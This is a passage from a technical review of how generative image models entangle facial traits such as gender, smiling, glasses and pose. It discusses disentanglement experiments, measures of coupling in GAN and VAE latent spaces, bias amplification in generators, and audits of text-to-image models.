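| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.09 | Smiling and gender (0.13) |
| No link | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Left-right head turn and gender |

Two traits correlated about as strongly as smiling and gender were only slightly more entangled than unrelated traits. Their entanglement score was more than four times that of the other pairs when the correlation was about as strong as that between lipstick and gender. The effect was much smaller in the other two collections that the team tested at every correlation strength, where the score rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20. Artificial objects are also far simpler than faces, so the comparison is only a rough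 guide.

When size and angle were strongly correlated in the training pictures, typically two numbers in the model's code each changed both traits. One made size and angle grow together, as they did in the training pictures. The other made one grow as the other shrank, over a smaller range. The code therefore mixed the traits but preserved the difference between them. The model could even reconstruct large objects at small angles, a combination absent from its training pictures.

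This explains why a few labels were enough to remove much of the mixing. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicted size and angle from the two mixed numbers, then replaced those numbers with the predictions. With 100 labelled pictures, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next strongest. With 10,000 labels, the score at the strongest correlation was still 0.15, about twice that of unrelated pairs. The linear method fails in some cases, such as when more than two numbers are mixed or when a trait, like colour, has no natural order.

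The team's other remedy is to train the model on pairs of pictures that differ in a single trait, without telling it which one. In 360 models trained this way, disentanglement improved greatly and was often perfect, however strong the correlation. For faces, two photographs of the same person with and without a smile would come close to such a pair, but a comparable pair for gender presentation would be much harder to obtain.

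Entanglement also affects programs that use the codes to make decisions. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Abbati and colleagues, 2019) measured how far predictions of one trait shift when another, sensitive trait changes. Across 12,600 models, the shift reached 15% to 25% in five of seven datasets, even though all the traits were independent. Träuble and colleagues used a variant of this measure and found substantially more unfairness between correlated traits, and the unfairness grew with the correlation. A smile detector built on entangled face codes could therefore give different results for men and women with the same expression.

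### Several correlations at once

Gender in CelebA is linked to many traits at once, including lipstick, neckties and glasses. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) extended the experiments to such cases with more than 20,000 models. On one artificial dataset, a standard VAE method scored 70.7 out of 100 for disentanglement without correlations and 71.6 with one strongly correlated pair of traits. The score dropped to 55.6 with two pairs and 37.1 with three. It was 38.0 when one trait correlated with all the others, the arrangement most like gender in CelebA.

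The score did not drop with one correlated pair, but that pair may still be entangled. Träuble and colleagues found that averaging scores over all traits can hide a single entangled pair. In another collection used by Roth and colleagues, one correlated pair cut the score from 32.2 to 9.5.

Many methods for separating traits train the numbers in the code to be statistically independent, which conflicts with data in which the traits are correlated. Roth and colleagues require only that every combination of values be possible, however rare. To compute their training penalty, they take each pair of numbers, list all combinations of the values that occur, and measure how far the most isolated combination is from the nearest actual code. Adding this penalty raised the score from 38.0 to 63.5 when one trait was correlated with all the others, but only from 37.1 to 47.9 when three pairs of traits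 were correlated.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model so that parts of different codes can be recombined into valid pictures, without requiring independence. On a similar scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.84 without correlations and 0.80 with three correlated pairs, so the steep decline in the earlier experiments is not inevitable.

The strength of the correlation also affects how well directions can be found. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that linear probes, simple classifiers that read a trait from a network's internal values, identified concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts reached 0.5, and less well beyond that. Gender's correlations with smiling and glasses are well below 0.5, while its correlations with lipstick and heavy make-up are above it.

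Longer training can also weaken a link. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) followed a diffusion model as it trained on CelebA, where blond men are rare. The model assigned a higher probability to pictures of blond men as training went on, which indicates that it relied less on the link between hair colour and gender.

### What happens when smiling men are missing

Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (*CoInD*, 2025) tested the extreme case on real faces. They removed every smiling man from CelebA and trained a diffusion model on the rest, with labels for gender and smiling. When they requested smiling men, a classifier found both traits in only 2.51% of the results. They also combined separate requests for "male" and "smiling" and gradually strengthened the smile. The faces smiled more but also gained long hair, earrings and make-up.

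Their remedy penalises the model during training if its response to two labels together differs from the sum of its responses to each alone. This raised the success rate for direct requests to 8.63%. The success rate for combined requests was 8.79%, below the 10.55% and 24.20% of two older methods, although the remedy's pictures looked more like real photographs of smiling men.

A model trained on more varied pictures did far better. Gaudi and colleagues further trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model already trained on a large web collection, on CelebA without the smiling men. Direct requests for a smiling man then succeeded 56.57% of the time, even without the remedy. The model had probably learned to generate smiling men from its earlier data.

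When the training data contains every combination but some are rare, a diffusion model can have a fault like the one in White's vector. Gaudi and colleagues showed this with coloured digits. Two of the ten colours made up about half of each digit's pictures, and the other eight shared the rest. When digit and colour were specified together, the model succeeded 99.98% of the time, so it could draw every combination. When it learned digit and colour requests separately and then combined them, it succeeded only 86.10% of the time. It had learned what a "4" looks like from a set of 4s in which two colours were too common, just as White's average smile came from a set of faces with too many women.

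*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) proposes a correction for such uneven data, but the correction assumes that every combination occurs at least sometimes. Balancing the data by repeating pictures has the same limit, because it can't add a combination that is missing from the collection.

However, a failed request does not prove that a model has merged two traits. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained diffusion models on CelebA with one combination of traits withheld. In the experiment on gender and smiling, the model at first produced smiling women when prompted for the missing combination. Later in training, it suddenly began to produce the right combination.

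When Park and colleagues requested women with hats, their model still drew women without hats after two million training steps. But from about 500,000 steps onwards, it drew women with hats if the team changed its internal values directly. The model had learned to combine the traits, but the request did not trigger that ability. Gaudi and colleagues did not try such an intervention, so their 2.51% may understate what their model could draw.

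Incomplete descriptions can entangle traits as well. Park and colleagues trained a model on small pictures of red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and deleted the word "red" from some of the triangles' descriptions. They then requested a blue triangle, a combination missing from the training pictures. With complete descriptions, the triangle came out blue. As they deleted the word more often, it came out purple and finally red, because the model had learned redness as part of being a triangle. Similarly, a text-to-image model could learn a smile as part of looking like a woman if its training captions often mention the woman but not her smile.

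## How strong are these couplings in face autoencoders and generators?

In one early, much-studied face generator, a GAN trained on CelebA-HQ, gender is strongly linked to glasses and barely linked to smiling or head pose. The link to glasses is similar in other models. The link to smiling varies between models, and sometimes within a single model, depending on how researchers found the direction.

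### Three ways to measure a coupling

The simplest measure of coupling is the cosine of the angle between two attribute vectors, which is n₁ᵀn₂ for vectors of length 1. A negative cosine means that strengthening one trait weakens the other. Values very close to zero mean little, because two random directions in a code of 512 numbers typically have a cosine within about 0.04 (1/√512) of zero.

A second measure looks at the faces a model generates. A program decodes many random codes, a classifier scores each face for both traits, and the coupling is the correlation between the two scores:

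ρ = Cov(s₁, s₂) / (σ₁σ₂).

Re-scoring tests the edit itself. A program moves a code along the direction for one trait, decodes it before and after, and has a classifier score the other trait in both pictures. The side effect is the average change:

Δ₂ = E[f₂(G(z + αn₁)) − f₂(G(z))],

where f₂ is the classifier's score for the second trait. Of the three measures, this comes closest to what a user of an editor would notice.

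Re-scoring can also show whether editing one trait changes a second trait's score more than the reverse edit does. The angle between the traits' directions and the correlation between the traits cannot show this, because both are the same whichever trait comes first. Suppose a trait's score rises by λ for each unit that a code moves along the trait's own direction. An edit of size α along n₁ then changes the second trait's score by αλ₂n₁ᵀn₂, while the same size of edit along n₂ changes the first trait's score by αλ₁n₁ᵀn₂. If λ is larger for age than for glasses, adding glasses changes the age score more than adding age changes the glasses score.

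### Gender, glasses, smiles and pose in a GAN

In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), the first InterFaceGAN paper, Shen, Gu and colleagues applied the first two measures to PGGAN, the GAN introduced with CelebA-HQ. They scored 500,000 generated faces and fitted the boundary for each trait to 14,000 of the codes. In the table, positive values link a trait with looking male, older, or turned to the right.

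| Pair of traits | Cosine of the directions | Angle | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 59° | 0.47 |
| Gender and age | 0.49 | 61° | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 68° | 0.35 |
| Gender and smiling | −0.10 | 96° | −0.08 |
| Gender and head pose | −0.05 | 93° | −0.02 |
| Glasses and smiling | −0.05 | 93° | −0.01 |

Smiling faces look slightly more feminine, as expected, but the link between gender and smiling is only about twice as strong as is typical for two random directions. The link between gender and head pose, measured only for turns to the left or right, is within the range of chance.

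Age explains only part of the link between gender and glasses. Holding age constant, the correlation in generated faces is

(0.47 − 0.42 × 0.35) / √((1 − 0.42²)(1 − 0.35²)) ≈ 0.38.

The GAN's correlation of 0.47 between gender and glasses is not directly comparable with the 0.20 between CelebA's Male and Eyeglasses labels, because the classifier's scores are continuous, while yes-or-no labels produce low correlations when a trait is rare. If each label were a cut-off on a hidden bell-shaped scale, CelebA's counts would imply a correlation of about 0.48 between the two scales. The GAN therefore seems to have reproduced the link at roughly the strength found in photographs. For smiling, the same conversion gives about −0.20, a stronger link than the GAN's −0.08. This difference is consistent with the weaker link between smiling and gender in CelebA-HQ, the subset used to train the GAN.

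The cosines also give an estimate of how much editing glasses or smiles changes apparent gender. PGGAN draws its codes from a standard normal distribution, so the codes have a standard deviation of 1 along any direction. If the gender boundary splits the generated faces in half, the average male-looking and female-looking faces are about 1.6 units apart along the gender direction. An edit of 3 units along the glasses direction moves a face 3 × 0.52 = 1.56 units towards male, nearly the whole distance. The same edit along the smile direction moves it only 0.3 units towards female, about a fifth of the distance.

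These predictions rely on a flat boundary describing each trait well. The boundaries work well for clear cases, classifying gender correctly 98.7% of the time and glasses 95.6% on high-confidence faces not used to fit them. Across the remaining 480,000 faces, the rates fell to 84.2% and 80.1%, so many faces are less clear-cut than the calculation implies.

Shen and colleagues' example edits are consistent with the cosines. Adding glasses to a face also changed its apparent age and gender, and making a woman look older also made her look male. Shen and colleagues were able to reduce both effects by projection, which removes the unwanted attribute's component from the edit direction.

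The agreement between the two columns of cosines and correlations is weaker evidence than it seems. If scores depend linearly on the code and the numbers in the code are independent with equal variance, the two measures must be equal:

correlation of scores 1 and 2 = n₁ᵀn₂.

The same classifier supplied the labels used to fit the boundaries and the scores used to compute the correlations. The match between the cosines and the correlations therefore supports the linear description of the latent space, but any error in the classifier would affect both columns. The correlations are slightly smaller than the cosines, as expected if part of each score varies independently of the fitted direction.

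### Why perpendicular directions can still be coupled

Shen and colleagues found that StyleGAN's intermediate codes, w, separated traits better than its random codes, z, particularly in large edits. But making a face older along the age direction in the intermediate space also added glasses, even though that direction was almost perpendicular to the one for glasses.

Projection was useless here because it subtracts the component that two directions share, and these two had a small cosine, so they shared almost none. A small cosine would normally suggest that such an edit is safe.

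For example, a generator might draw glasses either on a face of any age or as part of the look of an old face. A flat boundary between codes with and without glasses has only one slope. If most of the faces used to fit it get their glasses the first way, the boundary and the resulting glasses direction can largely miss the second.

The link between angles and correlations also breaks down in the intermediate space, for another reason. StyleGAN's training does not force the w codes into a normal distribution with independent numbers. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the codes, which records how their numbers vary together, the correlation between two linear scores is

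n₁ᵀΣn₂ / √(n₁ᵀΣn₁ × n₂ᵀΣn₂).

This equals n₁ᵀn₂ only when the numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally. For example, suppose a code has two numbers with a correlation of 0.5, one controlling glasses and the other age. The two directions are perpendicular, and editing along one doesn't change the other trait, but the traits still have a correlation of 0.5 across generated faces. Perpendicular directions can therefore occur with a side effect, as in StyleGAN, or with a skewed mix of faces and no side effect. Telling these cases apart requires re-scoring edited faces and counting how often the traits occur together in generated ones.

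### Different directions through the same generator

Re-scoring can also show whether a coupling comes from the generator or from the method used to find the direction. In *Uncovering Bias in Face Generation Models*, Muñoz, Zannone and colleagues (2023) edited faces from StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, trained on FFHQ. They found gender directions with InterFaceGAN, GANSpace and StyleSpace. GANSpace finds the directions in which codes vary most, without using labels, and a person then picks the one that seems to control gender. StyleSpace adjusts single channels inside the generator.

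For each strength of each edit, the team generated 10,000 faces and had DeepFace, a public face-analysis program, label their gender, age, ethnicity and emotion. Increasing the gender setting with StyleSpace, or with InterFaceGAN in either of the generator's latent spaces, reduced the share of faces labelled happy, but increasing it with GANSpace raised that share slightly.

If higher settings mean a more masculine face, as in Shen and colleagues' work, the decreases match the pattern in photographs, where women smile more. The increase with GANSpace shows that the same generator can make faces less happy or slightly happier, depending on which "gender" direction an editor follows. White's repair of his smile vector also suggests that side effects depend on the direction used, but he judged the result by eye.

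At high strengths, StyleSpace edits distorted the eyes, and a common measure of image quality did not detect the distortion. A classifier will still assign an emotion to a face with distorted eyes, so a change in its labels after a large edit may reflect the distortion rather than a coupling between traits.

### Attribute vectors in a flow and an autoencoder

Prabhu and colleagues looked for similar links in Glow, a flow model that can encode real photographs. They computed a vector for each of CelebA's 40 labels without balancing, as White had first done, and compared these vectors with the weights that link pairs of labels in their Ising model.

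Traits with larger weights had vectors closer together. The correlation between weight and cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) was −0.74, so the weights account for about 55% of the variation in distance. Prabhu and colleagues concluded that co-occurrence in the photographs strongly shaped the latent space.

However, computing the vectors as differences of averages would produce such a correlation in almost any model. If two labels mark mostly the same pictures, their vectors will be similar whatever the codes contain. Even if the codes were random noise, the cosine between two vectors would be close to the correlation between their labels. Repeating the calculation after shuffling the codes among the pictures would show how much of the −0.74 comes from this overlap and how much from Glow. Without that test, the result shows that vectors made from averages carry the dataset's correlations,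 but not that the model has merged the traits.

When Prabhu and colleagues moved faces along the vector for CelebA's Attractive label, men and women of different races gradually turned into young, white-skinned women with long blonde or red hair. Photographs of Barack Obama and Leonardo DiCaprio both changed this way. The vector for high cheekbones also added a smile, lipstick and feminine features, and the vector for baldness made faces heavier and more masculine, with goatees. Prabhu and colleagues proposed a correction that subtracts part of the vectors of neighbouring traits.

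Couplings also appeared in GAN-based editors designed to change only the requested trait. In AttGAN, turning down the Male setting added long hair and make-up, and adding a moustache to a young, less masculine face made the whole face older and more rugged. In DNA-GAN, adding glasses changed a person's apparent race. All of this evidence comes from selected pictures, so it shows that these side effects occur but not how often.

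One of these results also shows the limits of adding and subtracting directions. In AttGAN and a related editor, STGAN, turning up both Male and Blond Hair sometimes produced even more long hair than turning up Blond Hair alone, although Male might be expected to offset the long hair that comes with Blond Hair. The angle between two directions cannot predict such an interaction.

One autoencoder showed a much weaker coupling for smiling. Hou, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder*, trained a VAE on CelebA with codes of 100 numbers. Their training compared the features that an image-recognition network extracted from pictures, rather than the individual pixels. They computed vectors for 13 traits and correlated each pair. The smile vector had almost no correlation with most other traits, apart from a weak negative one with pale skin. Some other traits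 were clearly linked. Attractiveness correlated positively with make-up and negatively with looking male, and baldness correlated positively with grey hair and glasses.

This doesn't rule out a small coupling between smiling and gender. Two unrelated vectors of 100 numbers typically have a correlation between about −0.1 and 0.1, so a correlation as small as the −0.10 found in PGGAN would be hard to distinguish from chance. Hou and colleagues also presented the correlations as coloured circles rather than numbers. In their example, removing a woman's smile changed only her mouth, but they did not re-score the edited faces for gender.

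Smiling women appear close together on a map of 1,600 of the same VAE's codes. This is compatible with the near-zero correlation because the map arranges faces by the overall similarity of their codes. If the codes separate men from women and, independently, smiling from unsmiling faces, smiling women will form a cluster. They are also the largest of the four groups in CelebA. The map shows that both traits affect the codes, but not that changing one changes the other.

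### Do generators copy the skew or enlarge it?

A link of 0.47 in generated faces could match the link in the photographs or exaggerate it. Studies have reached different conclusions on this, though the changes they measured are often only a few percentage points.

Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, reported that a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ amplified the skews in its data. Their measure compares the actual shares of a trait with an even split:

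imbalance = Σ p log(p / u),

where p is the share of each value and u is what the share would be if all values were equally common. For a yes-or-no trait, the imbalance is zero at 50% and grows roughly with the square of the distance from 50%. It was higher in the generated faces for every trait they measured. Converting it back to percentages, on the assumption that they used natural logarithms, makes the changes easier to judge.

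| Trait | Imbalance in FFHQ | Imbalance in generated faces | Approximate share of the more common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.191 | 0.246 | 80% → 84% (no glasses) |
| Smiling | 0.002 | 0.040 | 53% → 64% |
| Gender | 0.0000009 | 0.002 | 50% → 53% |

The imbalance in smiling rose twentyfold, but that is a change of about 11 percentage points. The measure does not show which expression or which gender became more common.

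Tan and colleagues also found that the imbalance became more severe for combinations of traits. For gender and glasses together, it rose from 0.2228 to 0.2808. However, this figure mixes the skew of each trait with the link between them:

imbalance(A and B) = imbalance(A) + imbalance(B) + I(A; B).

The last term, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one trait helps predict the other, and is zero for unlinked traits. For gender and glasses it was 0.2228 − 0.191 = 0.032 in FFHQ and 0.2808 − 0.246 − 0.002 = 0.033 in the generated faces, both equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.25. The generator therefore reproduced the link almost unchanged, and nearly all of the increase from 0.2228 to 0.2808 came from glasses becoming rarer.

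The link between age and gender also stayed the same, at about 0.06. But the mutual information between age and glasses rose from 0.074 to 0.103, which corresponds to a correlation rising from roughly 0.39 to 0.45. So the generator strengthened the link between age and glasses, but neither of the two links that involve gender.

*Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (Perera and Patel, 2023) compares a diffusion model with StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN designed to learn from limited data. It measures gender, race and age, but not smiles or glasses. Women made up 55.3% of FFHQ and 58% of the faces that the diffusion model generated after training on it. In a subset of FairFace, a dataset that aims for racial balance, men made up 51.4% of the photographs and 54% of the generated faces. In both cases, the model enlarged the majority by less than three points. With tens of thousands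 of generated faces, sampling chance can't explain these changes, but a second model trained on the same pictures might have shifted by a different amount.

Perera and Patel also trained GANs and diffusion models on gender-balanced sets of 300 to 10,000 pictures. The GANs produced nearly equal numbers of men and women when trained on more than 1,000 pictures. The diffusion models were less balanced. When trained on 300 or 10,000 pictures from balanced FFHQ sets, they produced mostly women, but when trained on 1,000, they produced more men than women. A tendency to exaggerate an existing majority doesn't explain these results, since the training sets had no majority. Perera and Patel found that diffusion models trained on small sets reproduced some training pictures more often than others, which can skew the gender ratio.

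Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*. They trained diffusion models of three sizes and a GAN called BigGAN on CelebA, without labels or text prompts. To measure each trait's bias shift, they used the same classifier to label 10,000 generated faces and a separate set of CelebA photographs, then compared the two. BigGAN had clearly larger shifts than the large diffusion model, although the two scored similarly on picture quality. The small diffusion model also had larger shifts than the large one.

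For the large diffusion model, the average shift was as low as 0.71 percentage points for a group of traits that includes glasses and gender, and 3.25 points for a group that includes smiling, youth, lipstick and heavy make-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the classifier's boundary between yes and no. Few faces lie near the boundary for glasses, because most faces clearly have them or don't, but many lie near it for smiling, because smiles vary from a hint to a grin.

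Suppose that the scores of all generated faces are slightly higher than those of the photographs, by an amount δ. With the line at t and f(x) as the density of scores in the photographs, the shift is

|∫ f(x) dx| from t − δ to t ≈ δ × f(t).

If the change in scores, δ, is 0.3 and the density at the line is 0.1, the share of smiling faces changes by 3 percentage points. If the density for glasses is 0.005, the same δ changes the share of faces with glasses by only 0.15 points. A large change in the share of smiling faces may therefore mean that many faces smile very slightly more or less, not that the generator has replaced unsmiling people with smiling ones.

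The same explanation would fit Tan and colleagues' results, in which smiling changed by about 11 points and glasses and gender by only 3 or 4. But it would not show that the changes are harmless. Generated faces may really smile a little more than the photographs, even if the percentage exaggerates the difference.

### Why the studies disagree

The opposite rankings of GANs and diffusion models need not conflict, because the studies tested different models under different conditions. The two GANs, BigGAN and StyleGAN2-ADA, have different designs. Perera and Patel's comparison used at most 10,000 training images and a lightweight diffusion model, while Zhang and colleagues used about 160,000 images and found that model size mattered. Neither result supports a general rule about which kind of generator is less biased.

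The size of the shifts also depends on how the diffusion model removes noise. Zhang and colleagues found larger shifts with one procedure than with another, and used the one with smaller shifts in their main experiments because they wanted to test less biased generation. The low averages were therefore measured under favourable conditions.

Zhang and colleagues' choice of reference set may have had the opposite effect. They compared generated faces with CelebA's validation set because the classifier might have memorised parts of the training set. The validation set's roughly 1,000 celebrities are different people from the 8,000 the model learned from, so some of the measured shift could reflect differences between the two groups.

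Gender labels for the same photographs also differ between studies. Tan and colleagues measured the 70,000 photographs in FFHQ as almost exactly half male and half female, but 55.3% are female under the labels that Perera and Patel used. This five-point gap is larger than the 2.7 points by which Perera and Patel's diffusion model enlarged the female majority.

None of the three studies was designed to measure whether generators strengthen the links between traits. Shares of single traits can't be used to measure this, because a model could match CelebA's shares of smiling faces and of men exactly and still produce too many or too few smiling men. Tan and colleagues' figures for pairs of traits make the calculation possible for one generator, which did not strengthen the link between gender and glasses. Text-prompted models add captions and settings that favour typical pictures, so results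 from these simpler generators may not apply to them.

### Classifiers with the same couplings

Almost all of these figures depend on a classifier's predictions. Shen and colleagues' CelebA-trained classifier predicted gender, age, smiling and glasses together, so its gender prediction may itself be based partly on whether a face is smiling or wearing glasses, with a missing smile or a pair of glasses making "male" more likely. If so, the predicted gender would shift even when an edit changed only the smile or the glasses.

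Suppose that the gender score is the true degree of masculine appearance, g, plus a small contribution from the smile, s:

measured gender = g + c × s.

If g and s are unrelated and vary equally, their measured correlation will still be c / √(1 + c²). Shen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 between gender and smiling, which c = −0.08 is enough to produce. That entire correlation could therefore come from a classifier that gives the smile 8% of the weight it gives to everything else about gender. This problem is less likely to affect the near-zero figure for head pose, because Shen and colleagues calculated pose from the positions of facial features.

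The link with glasses would require a much larger error. To produce a correlation of 0.47 from unrelated traits, c would have to be about 0.53, meaning glasses would count more than half as much as the rest of the face. This seems unlikely, but a high accuracy score would not rule it out. Women with glasses make up only about 1.3% of CelebA's pictures, so a gender classifier could label every one of them male and still be right 98.7% of the time. The main gender classifier of Zhang and colleagues reached 98.4%. The informative test is the classifier's accuracy on women with glasses and on men without them, measured separately.

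Comparing photographs with generated faces is safer than measuring the strength of a coupling, provided that one classifier labels both. If the classifier overestimates the link between glasses and masculinity equally in both sets, much of the error cancels out, though less does if generated faces have flaws that photographs lack. Zhang and colleagues repeated their measurements with a second classifier of a different design and found similar shifts. However, both classifiers were trained on CelebA's labels, so the check could not reveal an error both had learned from those labels.

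Using a classifier not trained on CelebA does not remove the uncertainty either. Muñoz and colleagues used DeepFace to classify faces from FFHQ-trained generators and found more men than women. Perera and Patel used a classifier trained on FFHQ and found 58% women among faces from their own FFHQ-trained model. The difference may partly reflect the generators, but running both classifiers on the same generated faces would show how much comes from the classifiers. Zhang and colleagues also tried Llama 3.2 Vision, a general-purpose model that answered questions about each face without any training on CelebA. Its answers matched CelebA's labels 77% of the time on average, compared with 92% for their main classifier. Some of the mismatches are probably Llama's mistakes, and others may reflect labeling habits of CelebA's annotators that it had not learned.

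## Do text-to-image models show women and men with different expressions, accessories and poses?

A prompt for a text-to-image model can specify one trait and leave another open, so researchers can test a link between two traits in both directions. For example, they can ask for a woman or a man and see which faces smile, or ask for a happy or angry person and see whether the face looks female or male.

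Women in generated pictures smile more than men, by a wider margin than in CelebA. However, prompting for a happy person does not produce more women, while prompting for a sad, frightened or angry person produces far more men.

### How a prompt steers the picture

A text-guided diffusion model usually makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerates the difference between them:

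v = v(x, no prompt) + λ × (v(x, prompt) − v(x, no prompt)).

Here x is the unfinished picture and λ is the guidance scale, typically between 3 and 8. In theory, guidance makes the probability of producing a picture x proportional to p(x) × p(prompt | x)^λ, where p(prompt | x) is the probability that the prompt describes x. A high λ favours pictures that are especially typical of the prompt. If a smile makes "a woman" a more likely description of a picture, guidance will tend to add smiles.

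*Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured how differently models pose women and men. Doubling FLUX.1-dev's guidance scale from 2.5 to 5 widened the gap between women and men from 0.41 to 0.60 standard deviations. Doubling Stable Diffusion 3.5's from 3 to 6 widened it less, from 0.51 to 0.57.

### Smiles in pictures of people at work

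Early audits mostly used prompts for people in particular jobs. *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023) examined 15,300 pictures of 153 occupations from OpenAI's DALL-E 2. More women than men smiled and lowered their heads, particularly in occupations dominated by women, and the differences were larger than in Google Images. *Bias in Generative AI* (Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 8,000 portraits from DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Women smiled more in all three, while men looked more neutral or angry. Software labelled both gender and expression, so part of the link could come from the classifier associating the two.

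In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) coded by eye 602 pictures of people in 85 occupations, made by the image generators DALL-E 3 and Ideogram in spring 2024. In these pictures, 72.9% of the women were smiling, compared with 29.5% of the men. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41 between smiling and being a woman, three times as strong as in CelebA. The researchers found no difference in where women and men looked.

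The prompts named only a job, so women and men appeared in different occupations. Two-thirds of Ideogram's women were in jobs that mostly women do in Finland, and people of both genders smiled more in those jobs, so a gender difference in smiling could partly reflect occupation.

| Ideogram pictures | Women smiling | Men smiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs with over 60% women | 82% | 50% | 32 points |
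| Other jobs | 59% | 29% | 29 points |
| All jobs | 75% | 33% | 41 points |

The choice of jobs therefore explains about a quarter of the gap. The rest remains within these two broad groups, although the first row includes only 26 men. DALL-E 3 drew only 39 women, three of them in the other jobs, which is too few for the same comparison.

### Portraits without a job

Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, used prompts that named a gender instead of a job. In March and April 2025, they requested 384 portraits of "a man" and 384 of "a woman" from DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL.

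Counting smiles would have missed the difference between women and men, because everyone smiled in the DALL-E 3 portraits, as did 97.3% of people in the Stable Diffusion portraits, while only 0.8% did in Midjourney's. Weinmann and colleagues therefore measured the curve of the lips, using the method that Ginosar and colleagues had applied to yearbooks. Among smiling faces, the average angle was 16.6° for women and 14.0° for men, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations.

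Women's heads also tilted sideways more than men's, at an average of 7.7° compared with 5.6°. Most of this difference came from DALL-E 3. It was small in Stable Diffusion and not significant in Midjourney. Men's faces filled more of the picture in DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, but not in Stable Diffusion. The smile difference was more consistent than the pose differences, at least in the two services that drew smiling people.

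### Pictures that differ by one word

Chakraborty and colleagues compared generated pictures of women and men in the same job. The two pictures in each pair started from the same random noise, and their prompts differed only in the word "man" or "woman" (for example, "A realistic photograph of a woman working as" an engineer). Any consistent difference within the pairs must come from that word.

The team tested four models with downloadable weights: Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ. The 20 occupations ranged from electrician, where 2.9% of workers in the United States are women, to hairdresser, where 92.1% are. For each model, they generated 1,000 pairs to look for differences and another 1,000 to test a remedy.

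Chakraborty and colleagues drew their list of what to measure from the images themselves, whereas earlier audits had chosen it in advance. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model that can interpret images, describe each person's activity, gaze, expression, body, framing, clothing, grooming and objects. They told it to write "the person" and never mention gender, age or attractiveness. A program then grouped the descriptions into 533 to 599 concepts per generator, such as holding a tool. The team fixed this list before comparing women with men, so they could not pick the concepts with the largest gaps. Gemini then checked every picture for every concept.

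For each concept and job, the gap is

Δ = average of (z_woman − z_man),

where z is 1 if a picture shows the concept and 0 if not.

In all four models, women smiled more than men and furrowed their brows less. They were more often idle or posing, and less often performing a task or looking down at their work. The models gave men the tools of the job, as well as watches and glasses that the prompt had not mentioned. Men also wear glasses more often than women in CelebA. Age may again explain part of this difference, because the models drew men as older than women in 79 of the 80 combinations of model and occupation, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the model.

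In FLUX.1-dev's paired images of women and men, the share of women smiling was 34.4 percentage points higher than the share of men. In CelebA, the difference is about 13 points.

Gemini might still have labeled the same mouth differently on a woman than on a man. As a check, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same questions about 800 of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two models' agreement was 0.92 for looking at the camera and 0.71 for a slight smile. The main gaps between women and men all had the same direction in both sets of answers, but their sizes differed. The share of people performing a task was lower among women than men by 6 percentage points in Gemini's answers and 19 in Claude's. No human annotators checked the answers, so the direction of the gaps is better established than their size.

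### What a job title adds

To separate the effect of the job from that of the gender word, Chakraborty and colleagues also requested plain photographs of "a man" and "a woman". The gap for a job then has two parts:

gap with the job = gap without a job + what the job adds.

The generated women and men differed in smiles, jewellery and apparent age even when the prompt didn't mention a job. They differed in downward head pose and in whether they were performing a task only when the prompt named a job, and the overall difference in posture and activity tended to be larger in occupations with fewer women. Women had bare shoulders more often than men in plain portraits, but work clothes removed this difference.

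Part of this result follows from the design, because people in plain portraits have no task to perform and so the gap in performing one must be zero. The result for smiles is more informative because people can smile with or without a job. It also fits the stronger smiles that Weinmann and colleagues found in plain portraits of women.

The finding on head pose seems to contradict *Smiling Women Pitching Down*, in which women lowered their heads more than men. However, both the models and the comparison are different. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the earlier audit inferred gender from the pictures, so its women and men could be in different jobs. Head angle alone also cannot distinguish attention to work from a deferential pose. For example, a man repairing an engine looks down at his hands, while a woman posing beside it looks at the camera.

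The jobs with the largest gaps in posture and activity also differed across the four models. The rank correlations between models were only 0.04 to 0.45, so one model's results are weak evidence of how another will draw a particular occupation.

### Sharing the first steps

A diffusion model settles the layout of a picture before adding detail. In three of the four models, the layout difference between the woman's and the man's pictures reached 80% of its final size within about 12% of the steps. In PixArt-Σ, this took about 25% of the steps.

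To test how much these early steps determine the picture, Chakraborty and colleagues started with the prompt for one gender and then switched to the prompt for the other. The finished pictures kept 57% to 81% of the first prompt's layout. In models other than PixArt-Σ, only 50% to 81% of the pictures showed the gender requested after the switch. Starting every picture with the man's prompt would therefore give women the same working poses as men, but would often produce a man when a woman was requested.

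The team's remedy, early attribute marginalization, averages the two predictions instead:

- for the first K steps, v = ½v(x, man) + ½v(x, woman);
- afterwards, v = v(x, requested gender).

K covered 21% to 40% of the steps, depending on the model. Without guidance, the average favours pictures in proportion to √(p(x | man) × p(x | woman)), which is high only if a picture is plausible under both prompts.

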